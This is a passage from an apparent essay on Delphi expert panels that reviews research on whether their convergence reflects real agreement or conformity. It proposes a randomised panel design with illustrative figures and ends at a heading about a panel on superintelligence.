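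That makes the finding less impressive. On most questions, an answer near the middle of the group is better than one far from it. Students could therefore have kept their answers because many others had given similar ones, and been more accurate than average without any special knowledge. The theory is less likely to hold for a well-informed panellist who is far from the median, since people there are the most likely to move. Panellists also can't be relied on to recognise when they should keep their answers. In Dalkey's groups, the correlation between students' confidence and their accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.65.

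The theory also didn't explain all of the improvement. If people only move toward the group's average, the group can approach the accuracy of those who kept their answers but can't exceed it. Yet the whole group was more accurate than those students on 94 questions in the first round and 125 in the second. Some students must have moved further toward the truth than moving toward the average would have taken them.

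Dalkey compared the students' movements to the effect of two forces, one pulling them toward the median and the other toward the true answer. The pull toward the median was much stronger, but at any given distance from the median, students who were further from the truth moved more. Nobody had given them new facts, so he supposed that they had not used everything they knew in their first answers. A student who had guessed a very high number of telephones might see a lower median, remember how few households in Africa had electricity, and lower the estimate by more than they would have in response to the median alone.

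Dalkey's results also show that a narrow spread in the final round can make a panel look more accurate than it is. In the first round, the average error grew in proportion to the spread of the answers, so a narrow spread was a sign of accuracy, though a weak one for any single question (the correlation was 0.26). After feedback, the same spread went with a larger error. Dalkey wrote that there was good reason to say that "too much convergence" had occurred. A panel whose answers were close from the start therefore deserves more trust than one whose answers became equally close only after its members saw the median.

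Evidence from experts is less favourable still. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) compared expert forecasts with what actually happened and concluded that agreement among the experts did not predict how well their panel performed.

### What a score of twelve to two is worth

Dalkey's experiments began a long series. Rowe and Wright's *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999) reviewed the studies that compared Delphi panels with other ways of combining judgements. Delphi was more accurate than a simple average of independent answers in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. It did better than ordinary group meetings in five studies and worse in one, again with two ties.

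The first of these scores looks less decisive when the studies are examined individually. Rowe and Wright count significant improvements in only five of the twelve favourable studies, and two of those five may describe the same data. In five others, Delphi did better more often than not, or by a margin that was not statistically significant. The remaining two favoured it only under certain conditions. The unfavourable results were fairly clear by comparison. Delphi groups ended up less accurate than their own first-round averages on seven of eight items in one study and on three of four in the other. A tally also gives a tiny improvement the same weight as a large one.

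Jolson and Rossow's 1971 study, one of those with mixed results, is especially useful for judging the theory of errors. They gave almanac questions to panels of computing staff and naval personnel. The panels' answers became more accurate over the rounds when the questions concerned their own field, and less accurate when they did not. This fits the theory, because the panellists who stand firm may be the right ones to follow when some of the panel know a good deal about the subject, but when nobody does, who stands firm depends on temperament.

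Panellists can also keep converging in extra rounds after their accuracy has stopped improving. Rowe and Wright cite one experiment in which Delphi estimates improved up to the fourth round and then levelled off, and another in which they improved up to the third and then got worse.

A panel can't gain much from exchanging answers if its members all know the same things. In *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets*, Graefe gave 227 people ten factual questions that did not require them to combine separate pieces of knowledge. The four methods did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, though Delphi beat face-to-face meetings on two questions and matched them on the other eight.

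Even a convincing win for Delphi would leave the question of agreement open, because deference can improve an average as well as persuasion can.

### Numbers against reasons

Researchers have to vary the feedback to find out whether arguments have any effect beyond that of the median. In one of the RAND experiments, Dalkey had students whose estimates fell outside the interquartile range write down their reasons, and the organisers circulated a summary before the third round. A control group saw only the medians and quartiles. Neither group's accuracy changed significantly, and Dalkey concluded that the reasons had not helped. But the students who gave them were guessing, and he warned against assuming that the same would hold for "hard information", which he had not fed back in any of his experiments.

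Rowe and Wright set up a more informative comparison in 1996. They had people make forecasts and then reconsider them under one of three conditions:

- no feedback at all;
- the group's mean and median, without reasons;
- other people's reasons, without any averages.

Accuracy rose in all three conditions, but most among the people who had read reasons. They were the least inclined to change their forecasts, but when they did, they tended to move toward the correct answer. People in the other two conditions made larger changes, which did not tend toward the correct answer. Rowe and Wright took this to mean that informational influence is less compelling than normative influence, but more effective.

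The second half of that conclusion fits their results better than the first. People who had received no feedback also changed their forecasts more readily than people who had read reasons, and they had no majority to conform to. So it would be wrong to attribute all the extra movement among people who saw averages to conformity pressure. Some of it was probably the drift that occurs when people answer a difficult question twice. Reading reasons may have led people to change their forecasts only when an argument seemed to require it.

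Rowe and Wright report that an earlier study, by Best in 1974, similarly found that reasons and averages together could lead to more accurate judgements than averages alone. This conflicts with Dalkey's result, and the most likely explanation is that the reasons differed in content. A forecaster can learn something new from an argument about an election or a budget, but a student learns little from another student's guess about African telephones. Results from working panels are also mixed. Meijering and Tobi compared types of feedback on one such panel in 2016 and subtitled their paper *Mixed messages from a real-world Delphi experiment*.

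Another approach is to ask panellists why they changed their scores. *Vicarious thinking is a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys* (2020) collected such explanations from medical panels. Just under a quarter of the explanations cited time to reflect. About a fifth involved thinking about the question from someone else's position, and two-thirds of those, or roughly one in seven of all explanations, also mentioned having seen other participants' scores. Those scores may have influenced a larger share of the changes, since people don't always notice such influence and may not like to admit it.

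If reasons account for only some of the movement, it matters which other panellists are likely to move. Rowe, Wright and McColl, in *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures* (2005), considered the majority, a panellist's expertise and their confidence as possible influences. Confidence suits the theory of errors best, because people who know little should be less sure and so more willing to move.

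In the title of a later paper, Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues (2011) asked whether the Delphi process makes group forecasts more accurate or "simply" induces consensus. They studied people forecasting Australian rules football and found evidence that less confident forecasters are more likely to change their opinions. The theory of errors requires this, but it isn't enough to make a panel more accurate. The panel will become more accurate if its confident members are also the more knowledgeable ones, but if confidence depends on personality, the panel will converge on the view of whoever was most sure.

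The second possibility is a real danger. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, reviewed social psychology research and concluded that normative and informational pressures toward consensus remain in a Delphi panel. They warned that a panellist's confidence may signal status rather than expertise, so organisers who show each answer with its author's confidence may be bringing back some of the influence that anonymity was supposed to remove.

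### A majority that always disagreed

Real panels are an inefficient way to study these influences. Each panellist's feedback depends on the other panellists' answers, so a panel of nine counts as a single observation. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) calculated that a proper comparison between panels of five and panels of nine would need 60 panels of each size, or 840 people. They proposed a simulated-group method that needs 120 people, plus a smaller number to supply the feedback.

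The researchers first collect answers and rationales from one set of people. A different set of people then answer the same questions alone, see a selection of the stored answers presented as coming from fellow panellists, and decide whether to revise their own. To participants, this looks like an ordinary two-round Delphi panel, but the researchers can control the size of the majority and the variety of the arguments, and each participant counts as a separate observation. Unlike the false-feedback experiments, this method uses answers and arguments that people really gave, and only the proportions are artificial.

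Bolger and colleagues used the method with 252 people, apparently the same ones whose workload Belton and colleagues measured. First, 30 other people answered ten yes-or-no questions about forthcoming events, such as whether Vladimir Putin would send troops into another country's territory, and gave three rationales for each answer. Each of the 252 then gave an answer, a rationale and a confidence rating between 50 and 100%. After that, they saw 6 to 18 of the first group's answers. However many they saw, two-thirds contradicted their own.

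Participants changed few of their answers, just over one in ten even in the conditions with the most movement. There was no comparison group that answered twice without feedback, so some of those changes might have happened anyway.

This is hard to reconcile with a strong tendency to conform. On every question, participants learned that most of the group disagreed with them, and they could have joined the majority with one click. Deutsch and Gerard's anonymous students repeated the group's error on about a quarter of the trials, even though they could see the right answer. But those students faced a unanimous group, while a third of each simulated group always agreed with the participant. Having one or two allies may be enough to make people comfortable disagreeing with the majority.

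The result counts just as much against simple deference. Suppose that everyone, including the participant, has an independent 70% chance of being right. In a group of seven, four people oppose the participant's answer and three support it, counting the participant. The opposing answer then has a 70% chance of being correct. In a group of nineteen, twelve oppose it and seven support it, and the chance is almost 99%:

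(0.7 / 0.3)⁵ ≈ 69, or odds of about 69 to 1

Participants who reasoned this way would have changed their answers more often as the group grew. Instead, they changed less often in groups of ten than in groups of seven. The rate rose again in groups of 13 to 19, but the differences were small. Bolger and colleagues speculate that people weighed the arguments in small groups, had too much to read in medium ones, and relied on how many people held each view in the largest. People may also have discounted the extra opponents because those opponents had probably all read the same news stories.

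People who scored higher on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking changed more often. Initial confidence made no difference, which conflicts with the football study, although average confidence was fairly high at 77% and participants did not see one another's ratings. A greater variety of arguments did not in itself produce more change.

Changes for the better and for the worse were about equal in number, so the participants as a whole became no more accurate. The arguments may still have helped lead people to the truth, because there were more correct answers to abandon than wrong ones. On eight of the ten questions, most participants started with the correct answer, and they were evenly split on the other two. If, say, 65 of every 100 first answers were correct, and four correct and four wrong ones changed, then people who were wrong would have been nearly twice as likely to change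 their answer (11% compared with 6%).

The majority can't have caused that difference, because the researchers had arranged for it to disagree with everyone, whether they were right or wrong. The difference may have come from better arguments on the correct side, or from doubts that the confidence ratings failed to capture. It also wasn't consistent, since improvements outnumbered mistakes on most questions but mistakes were well ahead on one. Forecasters can be misled by a persuasive argument for an event that then doesn't happen.

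The arrangement also removed an advantage that real panels often have. If most panellists start out right, the majority moves the others toward the right answer and puts no pressure on those who already have it. In this experiment, everyone who was right faced a majority that was wrong. It was therefore a severe test of whether reasons could improve accuracy, and its result doesn't show that ordinary Delphi feedback fails to improve accuracy. Bolger and colleagues caution against reading it as evidence that Delphi is useless.

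Several features of the experiment would have limited how often participants changed their answers. The questions were yes-or-no, so a participant whose confidence fell from 90% to 55% still counted as unmoved. Participants had just written a rationale for their answer, and in Deutsch and Gerard's study, writing answers down had made students much harder to sway. Being in the minority ten times in a row may have made some participants suspicious of the feedback. They were also members of the public recruited online, with no colleagues to disappoint and no reputation at stake. Bolger and colleagues note that opinions usually change substantially in real Delphi panels, and suspect that their task or participants explain the difference.

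Judging by the experiment, people can probably resist an anonymous majority. But we can't infer from it how a professor would behave on a panel whose organisers know her name, when she is estimating a probability and can move five points toward the median without feeling that she has given in.

### Why two crowd experiments disagree

On numerical questions, people usually move partway toward other people's answers. In two well-known experiments outside the Delphi literature, researchers reached opposite conclusions about how this affects a group's accuracy.

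In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and paid them for accurate estimates of facts about Switzerland, such as its population density. Each student answered every question five times. Between attempts, they saw nothing, the group's average, or everyone's individual estimates, depending on the condition. Among the students who saw other people's answers, the estimates converged and the students became more confident, but the group's collective error did not improve.

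Becker, Brackbill and Centola reported a more encouraging result in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017). They put people into online networks of forty and asked each person to make an estimate, then revise it twice. In some networks, everyone had the same number of neighbours and saw the average of those neighbours' answers. In others, one person at the centre was visible to everyone else. The evenly connected groups became more accurate as their estimates converged. The centralised groups moved toward the central person's estimate, which made them more accurate if that estimate lay in the direction of the truth and less accurate if it didn't.

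Their explanation for the improvement is close to Dalkey's. People whose first estimates were more accurate gave less weight to their neighbours' estimates, so the group average shifted toward them. In an evenly connected network, no one's position gives them extra influence, so the slightly greater influence of the more accurate people can determine where the average moves. In a centralised network, the influence of whoever is at the centre outweighs theirs.

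The shape of the network can't fully explain why the two experiments disagree. Nobody occupied a central position in Zurich either, since every member contributed equally to the average. Group size is a more plausible cause. Accurate people only tend to move less, so the most stubborn person in a group of twelve may easily be wrong. In a group of forty, such accidents are more likely to cancel out. Lorenz and colleagues also asked only a handful of questions, so they could have missed a modest improvement.

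Whether a group appears to move toward the truth also depends on how researchers average its estimates. Becker and colleagues concentrated on the ordinary mean. Lorenz and colleagues used the geometric mean, which suits questions where some guesses are a hundred times larger than others. Suppose two people estimate 10 and 1,000. Their ordinary mean is 505 and their geometric mean is 100. If both move halfway toward 505, they reach 257.5 and 752.5. The ordinary mean is still 505, but the geometric mean has risen to about 440. If the true answer is 100, the error of the geometric mean has grown from zero to about 340, while the error of the ordinary mean is still 405.

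A Delphi panel in which everyone receives the same median resembles the evenly connected networks, which is somewhat reassuring for its organisers. But written feedback can upset that balance. If the organisers send thirty panellists the median together with one forceful rationale, the writer of that rationale gains something like the central position in Becker's networks. The panel will then do well if the writer they chose was right.

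## Designing a panel that can separate agreement from conformity

Organisers decide what panellists see between rounds, and they can leave part of that decision to chance. If a random half of a panel sees the group's median and the other half doesn't, a clear difference between the halves afterwards probably comes from the median. A panel built on this idea has seven steps:

1. Fix the question, the consensus threshold and the analysis.
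2. Collect answers and rationales before anyone sees feedback.
3. Assign panellists at random to different kinds of feedback.
4. Ask for a reason with every second answer.
5. Publish the minority's case beside the majority's.
6. Hold a private re-ballot.
7. Repeat the exercise with a fresh panel.

### Fixing the rules before anyone answers

RAND's current manual, *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023), covers most of the first step. It advises organisers to enter their plan in a public registry before they collect any data. The plan should name the measure of consensus, because that choice can decide the result. When members of the RAND team tried five common types of measure, the findings ranged from consensus on almost every question to consensus on none.

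A threshold can cap disagreement as well as require agreement. *‘More of an art than a science’?* (Drumm, Bradley and Moriarty, 2021) lists a panel on pharmacist prescribing in Qatar that required at least 70% of panellists to agree and fewer than 15% to disagree. The twenty engineers who rated yearly bridge inspections would have met the first condition, because 75% agreed, but failed the second, because 20% strongly disagreed.

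The rating scale has to stay the same too. Another panel on that list, about pharmacists' work in disasters, dropped the neutral midpoint after the first round. Anyone who had chosen the midpoint then had to take a side, so some of the later agreement may have come from the new scale.

Khodyakov and colleagues also recommend a fixed number of rounds and generally advise against stopping when the panel reaches consensus, since people who disagree may change their answers just to finish. They also advise leaving out an "I do not know" option because experts can give a best guess and revise it later. That advice suits this design less well, because an expert who is guessing has the least reason to keep an answer that differs from the median, and the organisers need to know who was guessing. The organisers could instead let panellists skip a question and report how many did, which the manual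 mentions as an alternative.

### Four kinds of feedback

Everyone then answers alone and writes a rationale. These first answers show how much the experts agreed before they could influence one another, and the rationales show which arguments each person already knew.

In an invented trial, the organisers next divide the panel at random into four groups, or arms. The ratings in each arm start with a standard deviation of 1.00, and everyone answers the same question a second time.

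| Arm | What panellists see before answering again | Standard deviation at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Re-asking only | Their own first answer | 0.95 |
| Statistics only | Their own answer, the group's median and a histogram | 0.70 |
| Reasons only | Their own answer and the group's arguments | 0.85 |
| Both | All of the above | 0.60 |

The statistics should summarise the whole panel's first answers. If they summarised each arm separately, one arm might by chance see a higher median than another, and the organisers would be comparing two medians as well as two kinds of feedback. Using only first answers also keeps the second answers independent, since nobody's revision affects what anyone else sees. A third round with new summaries would end that independence, so the main comparison should use only the first revision.

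Panellists who receive twelve rationales for a high rating and three for a low one can infer which rating is more popular. The organisers should therefore pass on each distinct argument once, in random order, without its author's rating or the number of people who made it. They should also give every arm the same deadline, long enough for the arms that have more to read, because Khodyakov and colleagues warn that severe time pressure can itself force a consensus.

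A real-time Delphi panel, where the software updates the group's results continuously, is a poor setting for this trial because panellists see different feedback depending on when they log in.

### What each comparison identifies

| Comparison | Difference | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Re-asking arm, before and after | 0.05 | Second thoughts, corrected mistakes, outside events |
| Statistics only against re-asking | 0.25 | Seeing the numbers |
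| Reasons only against re-asking | 0.10 | Reading the arguments |
| Both against statistics only | 0.10 | Reading the arguments when the numbers are also visible |
| Both against reasons only | 0.25 | Seeing the numbers when the arguments are also visible |

The re-asking arm is necessary because opinions can change for reasons unrelated to the panel. Khodyakov and colleagues describe a panel on opioid policies that was under way when the COVID-19 lockdowns began. The lockdowns and the new rules on remote medical care affected the experts' ratings of policies involving such care. An event like that reaches all four arms, so organisers can measure its effect in the re-asking arm, which receives no feedback.

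Most ordinary panels that circulate rationales resemble the arm that saw both the numbers and the arguments. The spread in that arm fell by 0.40. Seeing the numbers accounted for 0.25 of that fall, or nearly two-thirds, seeing the arguments for 0.10, and being asked again for 0.05.

The parts add up because the numbers narrowed the spread by the same amount with and without the arguments. In a real trial, panellists who had read good arguments might pay less attention to the median, which would make the last difference in the table smaller than 0.25. Whether the two effects are equal also depends on how the organisers measure narrowing. In proportional terms, the numbers cut the spread by 26% without arguments and by 29% with them. The registered plan should therefore specify the measure.

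A smaller fall in the standard deviation in the reasons arm doesn't mean that reasons had less influence. If everyone on the bridge panel reads about road salt and lowers their estimate by ten years, the argument has moved the whole panel, but the spread doesn't change. A good argument can even widen the spread if it convinces only some panellists. Organisers should compare how far the averages and the individual answers moved, as well as the standard deviations.

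The 0.25 attributed to the numbers still combines the effects of deference, conformity pressure and any mistakes that the median prompts panellists to correct. Adding panellists to the arm would measure the combined effect more precisely but would not separate the causes. To separate them, the organisers have to change something that affects one motive more than another.

### Secret and attributable answers

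Conformity pressure should depend on who can see a panellist's answer, but the median provides the same evidence either way. So the organisers can randomly divide the statistics arm again. For half the panellists, the organisers can see who gave each second answer. The other half answer through a system that hides their identities even from the organisers, as Khodyakov and colleagues note some Delphi software already does. Each panellist can choose a code that links their two answers without revealing their name.

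Suppose that, among panellists who see the numbers, the spread ends at 0.66 for those the organisers can identify and 0.74 for those they can't. In the re-asking arm, it ends at 0.95 either way. Seeing the numbers therefore reduces the spread by 0.29 when answers are attributable and by 0.21 when they are secret. The 0.08 difference is the part of the reduction that depends on being identifiable.

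This comparison probably understates conformity pressure, because people can dislike standing apart even when nobody will know. Attribution may also make people stick to their first answers, as signing a sheet did for Deutsch and Gerard's students. The organisers should therefore collect first answers under the same conditions and tell panellists only afterwards whether their second answers will be secret. The comparison could also overstate conformity pressure, because experts who know that someone will read their answers may think harder, and a careful expert might rightly give the other answers more weight.

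The test fails if panellists don't believe their answers are secret, so the organisers should ask them whether they believed this. Deutsch and Gerard compared anonymous with face-to-face answers in the laboratory, but none of the Delphi experiments described here randomly chose which answers to hide from the organisers.

### Feedback from more and less expert peers

How much a panelist defers should also depend on who gave the answers. A bridge engineer has good reason to follow specialists in cable corrosion and much less reason to follow people who know less about it than she does. If she only wants to avoid being the odd one out, the specialists' knowledge should matter less to her.

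Organisers can test this without deceiving anyone. Before the panel begins, they sort the members by a measure of expertise they have justified, such as scores on test questions in the field. After the first round, they calculate separate medians for the more expert and less expert halves. These medians will usually differ, so if people move further after seeing the experts' median, the cause could be the number rather than the label. To isolate the label's effect, organisers show each median to two random groups, telling one which half the median came from and the other only that it is the median of "some other panellists". Both descriptions are true, and both groups see the same number.

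Suppose panellists move 40% of the way towards the more expert half's median when told its source, and 25% when not. For the less expert half's median, they move 15% of the way when told its source and 25% when not. They are then taking knowledge into account, as deference predicts. If all four figures were 25%, deference would be harder to defend as the explanation, although some panellists might distrust the organisers' measure of expertise.

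The first result is ambiguous because panellists may want to please experts as well as learn from them. Combining the labels with secret answers would help separate these motives. If the experts' label has the same effect when nobody can identify the panellist, a wish to please the experts is less likely to be the cause.

Research on mixed panels gives some reason to expect an effect. Khodyakov and colleagues cite studies that seem to suggest that experts' views are more likely to persuade laypeople on mixed panels, while experts change their answers more on expert-only panels. Those studies compared panels with different mixes of members. They did not randomise the labels on the same numbers, and none of the experiments described here has done so on a Delphi panel.

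### True numbers that differ by chance

False feedback clearly reveals how much the group's numbers influence panellists, but it distorts the panel's answer. *Leading the Herd astray* reports an experiment in which 12,207 participants in an online music market saw the songs' true popularity reversed. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, though the reversal didn't hold for the market as a whole. An organiser who gave experts false feedback couldn't publish their final estimate as advice, and the experts might refuse to serve again.

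A truthful alternative is to show each panellist the answers of three colleagues drawn by lot, instead of the whole panel's median, with a note explaining how the organisers chose them. On the bridge panel, an engineer who said 50 years might see genuine answers of 20, 35 and 40 (median 35) or 55, 80 and 120 (median 80).

On a large panel, the organisers can then compare people who started with similar answers but drew different samples. If those who saw a median of 80 finish nine years higher on average than those who saw 35, each extra year in the sample median moved the answers by a fifth of a year (9/45). People's views didn't affect which sample they drew, so this figure measures the influence of the number itself. It will probably understate the influence of the whole panel's median, because sensible people give three answers less weight than thirty.

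The simulated groups of Bolger and colleagues also use real answers, but not truthfully labelled ones.

Truthful designs don't require organisers to explain every hypothesis in advance. Khodyakov and colleagues say that panellists should give informed consent and know how the study will collect its data. Organisers can meet both conditions by telling everyone at the start that panellists will receive different kinds of accurate feedback, then explaining the comparisons at the end.

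### Asking for reasons and coding them blind

Each panellist should write why they changed or kept their first answer. The request should come only after they submit their second answer, so that the prospect of explaining that answer doesn't affect it. If only those who changed their answers had to explain, keeping the first answer would become the easy option. The old RAND rule did the reverse, since it made outliers justify themselves and so made moving toward the group easier.

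At least two raters then code the explanations without knowing the panellist's arm or ratings, or whether the panellist moved toward the group. They record whether each explanation contains an argument missing from the panellist's first rationale and, if so, whether that argument was in the material the organisers circulated. An engineer who first wrote about traffic and now cites road salt has probably learned something from the panel, whereas "on reflection, 65 seems more realistic" gives no argument.

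Mentions of the group, such as "like most of the panel", would reveal which arm the text came from, so an assistant can record and remove them before the raters see it.

Raters may often agree just by chance. Suppose two raters each find a new argument in 40 of 100 explanations and give the same verdict on 82. Chance would produce 52 matches, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.63. If kappa were close to zero, the organisers would need clearer coding rules before drawing any conclusions.

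Blind coding can't detect a panellist who moved because of the median and then looked for a respectable reason. The statistics arm provides a partial check because its members received no arguments. If 30% of those who moved in that arm cite a new argument, they either thought of it themselves or invented a justification. If the figure is 50% among those who saw both numbers and reasons, only the extra 20 percentage points are evidence that circulated arguments changed what people wrote.

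*Vicarious thinking is a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys* showed that organisers can collect and classify such explanations. None of the studies described here has used the statistics arm to estimate how many of these explanations are rationalisations.

### Minority reports and two designs that protect dissent

The published result should let panellists who still disagree explain why. Drumm and colleagues repeat an old warning from the Delphi literature that a "tyranny of the majority" can overwhelm a panellist who has the better insight. Khodyakov and colleagues recommend publishing anonymous quotations from dissenters, which gives readers some idea of the objections. A minority report goes further because the dissenters write or at least approve the text, so the organisers can't use a weak quotation to represent a strong case.

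The organisers should promise this report at the start. A holdout then knows that keeping an unpopular answer will have some effect, and has less reason to give in or leave. The promise could also encourage people to dissent just to be published, so the organisers should tell panellists that they can submit a report only if it matches their private answer. None of the panels described here has tested whether the promise changes the final distribution.

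Murray Turoff's 1970 Policy Delphi is designed to draw out disagreement. *The Delphi Technique*, an overview of the method, says it is meant to produce "the strongest possible opposing viewpoints" for policymakers to consider. According to Khodyakov and colleagues, organisers recruit up to about fifty people, deliberately including some with extreme views. Panellists often begin by proposing policies and describing their likely consequences. They then rate each policy for importance, desirability and feasibility, and say how confident they are. In the next round they see the ratings, explain their own and may suggest different wording, which can add new options to the list.

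Rating desirability and feasibility separately is particularly useful. Two panellists may both oppose a bridge toll, one because she thinks it unfair and the other because he thinks drivers will avoid it. A single rating would record them as agreeing. Evidence about drivers might change his mind but not hers.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) protects dissent differently. Experts look into the question and make private estimates, usually giving a lowest and highest plausible value as well as a best guess. They then see one another's estimates and discuss the reasons with a facilitator. Each makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree.

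| | Policy Delphi | IDEA |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To set out the options and objections | To estimate a quantity or probability |
| Role of discussion | To draw out opposing cases | To share evidence before a private estimate |
| Result | A range of positions with reasons | A combined estimate |
| How it protects dissent | It seeks out and reports opponents | It doesn't ask the experts to agree |
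| What it leaves unexplained | Whether opponents could come to agree | Why estimates moved after discussion |

The Policy Delphi and IDEA both remove the organisers' reason to press holdouts. But neither normally includes a comparison group, so convergence in either could still come from persuasion, deference or pressure. A Policy Delphi would be a good way to gather arguments before the four-arm trial, because the reasons arm can only test arguments that someone has thought of. IDEA's discussion could be a fifth arm, with panellists giving their second answers privately, as in the other arms.

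### A secret vote after the panel has finished

In the private re-ballot, the organisers ask the original question again several weeks after the last round. They don't show panellists the group's result or their own earlier answers, and they collect everyone's answers through the same secret system. The engineer who wrote 70 years while believing 120 can now write 120 without anyone knowing that she changed her answer.

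Suppose the spread in the statistics arm rises from 0.70 to 0.80 at the re-ballot, while the reasons arm goes from 0.85 to 0.86 and the re-asking arm stays at 0.95. Before the re-ballot, the spread in the statistics arm was 0.25 lower than in the re-asking arm, and two-fifths of that difference has now disappeared. That would be a warning that some panellists had moved their answers closer to the group's without changing their minds.

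Forgetting could have the same effect, since a panellist who sensibly deferred to the median may no longer remember it. O'Brien's review mentions two studies in which convergence decayed as the time between rounds grew. After the vote, the organisers can ask panellists what they remember of the group's result. If those who remember it accurately went back to their old answers as often as those who don't, forgetting is a poor explanation.

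Selective attrition can also affect the re-ballot, so the organisers need to calculate the same worst-case bounds as for any other round. None of the panels described here held a secret vote of this kind. Veugelers and colleagues' final confirmation round came closest, but the organisers asked a committed panel to confirm its results.

A fresh panel can consider the reasons without having seen the median, which the original members can't do. The organisers recruit new experts by the same rules and divide them at random into two halves. One half answers unaided, while the other first reads all the original panel's arguments, without being told how many people supported each.

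Suppose the original bridge panel's median moved from 50 years to 62, and the new experts who read nothing give a median of 51. If those who read the arguments give a median of 61, the arguments are enough to explain almost the whole shift. If they give 52, most of the shift came from something else, such as the numbers or the particular people on the first panel. This is close to a direct test of agreement, though none of the studies described here tried it either. It also depends on the written arguments conveying what the original panellists learned.

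### Panels that cannot see one another

A panel that converges might have converged on a different answer with a few different members. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) studied this possibility with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were split into eight "worlds" and also saw how many times each song had been downloaded, counting only earlier participants in their own world.

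In every world where participants could see download counts, the popular songs were more popular and the unpopular ones less popular than among people who chose independently. Which songs were popular also varied more between these worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Salganik and colleagues measured this by comparing each song's share of downloads between pairs of worlds, then making the same comparison between two halves of the independent group, which they split at random a thousand times.

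The songs that the independent participants chose most often never did very badly, and those they chose least often never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. A second experiment listed the songs by download count, with the most downloaded at the top, and their success became both more unequal and less predictable. Salganik and colleagues wrote that the more people know about others' choices, "the greater agreement they will seem to display".

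Someone who saw only one of the eight worlds would have noticed strong agreement and might have attributed it to the quality of the songs. The same could happen to a reader of a single Delphi panel. If separate panels drawn from the same pool of experts each converge, but on different answers, the opinions that happened to be prominent early on probably influenced those answers.

The comparison with the music market has limits. Musical taste has no correct answer, and the participants arrived one after another, so a few early downloads could influence everyone who followed. Conventional Delphi panellists all answer alone before they see any feedback, so no one has the advantage of going first. Real-time Delphi panels are closer to the music market because later panellists see what earlier ones have said, though Khodyakov and colleagues cite research in which these panels gave results similar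 to conventional ones. Any panel that puts the most popular rationale first also resembles the music market's ordered list, which is another reason to randomise the order.

Khodyakov and colleagues recommend randomly assigning experts to at least two panels that run at the same time and follow the same procedure. They also describe carrying forward the items that both panels agree on. This guards against results that depend on who happened to be on a panel, but not against a mistake that all the experts share or two panels conforming to the same popular view.

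Two panels can also disagree by chance without any social influence. Suppose 70% of all bridge engineers would support a statement, and the organisers draw two panels of twenty with a threshold of 75%. Each panel has a 42% chance of reaching the threshold. The chance that one reaches it and the other doesn't is about 49%:

2 × 0.416 × 0.584 ≈ 0.49

So different verdicts from two panels prove very little. To get the baseline that Salganik and colleagues used, the organisers can split the re-asking arm into random groups of the same size many times and measure how far apart the groups usually finish when nobody has seen anyone else's answer. If panels with feedback finish much further apart than that, feedback has made the result depend on who was on the panel.

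Using the spread within the final panels for this purpose would be a mistake, because an ordinary chance gap between panels would look like a real disagreement. With thirty people per panel and a first-round standard deviation of 1.00, the chance difference between two panel averages has a standard error of about 0.26. If the spread within each panel then falls to 0.60, the same calculation gives 0.15, although each panel still has the same thirty people and the averages may not have moved.

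### What the design costs in panellists

The four-arm trial needs far more experts than most panels have. For two arms that end with standard deviations s₁ and s₂, a rough estimate of the number needed in each arm is

n ≈ 1 + (2.8 / ln(s₁/s₂))²

where ln is the natural logarithm. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, if the answers are roughly bell-shaped. The difference between re-asking and statistics, 0.95 against 0.70, needs about 85 people per arm, or 340 in all. The difference between re-asking and reasons, 0.95 against 0.85, needs about 635 per arm, or 2,540 in all. For the secrecy test, 0.74 against 0.66, each half needs about 600.

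These numbers fall if the organisers use the first answers as well as the second. If the two correlate at 0.9 in every arm, adjusting for the first-round spread reduces the requirement by about two-thirds, to 30 people per arm for the effect of statistics and 220 for the effect of reasons. A large Delphi panel could then make the first comparison, but most would still be too small for the second.

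If a panel has many questions, each panellist can serve in every arm. On a panel with twenty questions, an expert might see nothing new on five, statistics on five, reasons on five and both on the rest, and the assignment of questions would vary from person to person. Nelson used a version of this design with his Air Force officers. Comparing each expert with themselves controls for differences in stubbornness. However, an argument about one question may affect the answer to another, and the design can't help a panel with only one question.

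Organisers who can recruit only thirty or forty experts should probably give up on separating all the causes. They can still collect first answers with rationales, ask everyone to explain their second answer, publish a minority report and hold a re-ballot without recruiting anyone else. If they can split the panel at random once, one group should see only the reasons and the other should see the reasons with the numbers. Every panellist then gets the arguments, and comparing the groups shows how much the numbers add, provided the effect is large.

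With more arms, dropout is also more likely to bias the comparison. The arms with reasons take longer to complete, so busy people may leave them more often. The organisers should report dropout for each arm and recalculate the results under different assumptions about the missing answers.

### Reporting with RAND's guidance

A reader can use these checks only if the organisers publish what happened in each arm. Khodyakov and colleagues ask for the dates of every round, the number of panellists in each, and the denominator used for participation rates, since 80% of those invited is very different from 80% of those who completed the previous round. They also want organisers to name their funders, explain how they handled missing answers and say which kinds of panellist dropped out. Organisers of a randomised panel should also publish the results for every arm, including those where nothing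 changed, and either the linked individual answers or an independent analysis of them.

The manual ends with a checklist of sixteen items for judging a finished panel. Four are core items, one for each of the method's defining characteristics. Failing any of these should lower the panel's overall rating by at least one level, for example from high quality to moderate.

This rule could penalise the design described here if an assessor applied it literally. To pass the item on feedback, organisers must show panellists the group's response to each question and how their own answers compare with it. The design deliberately withholds that information from the re-asking and reasons-only arms. An ordinary panel with no comparison group would pass, even though it couldn't show why the answers converged. Under the manual, however, assessors should judge the core items in a way that suits the type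 of Delphi, and explain which items mattered most. Organisers should therefore state in their registered plan that the missing feedback is part of the experiment, and identify the arm that received the full Delphi procedure.

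## Judging a panel that says superintelligence can be built safely

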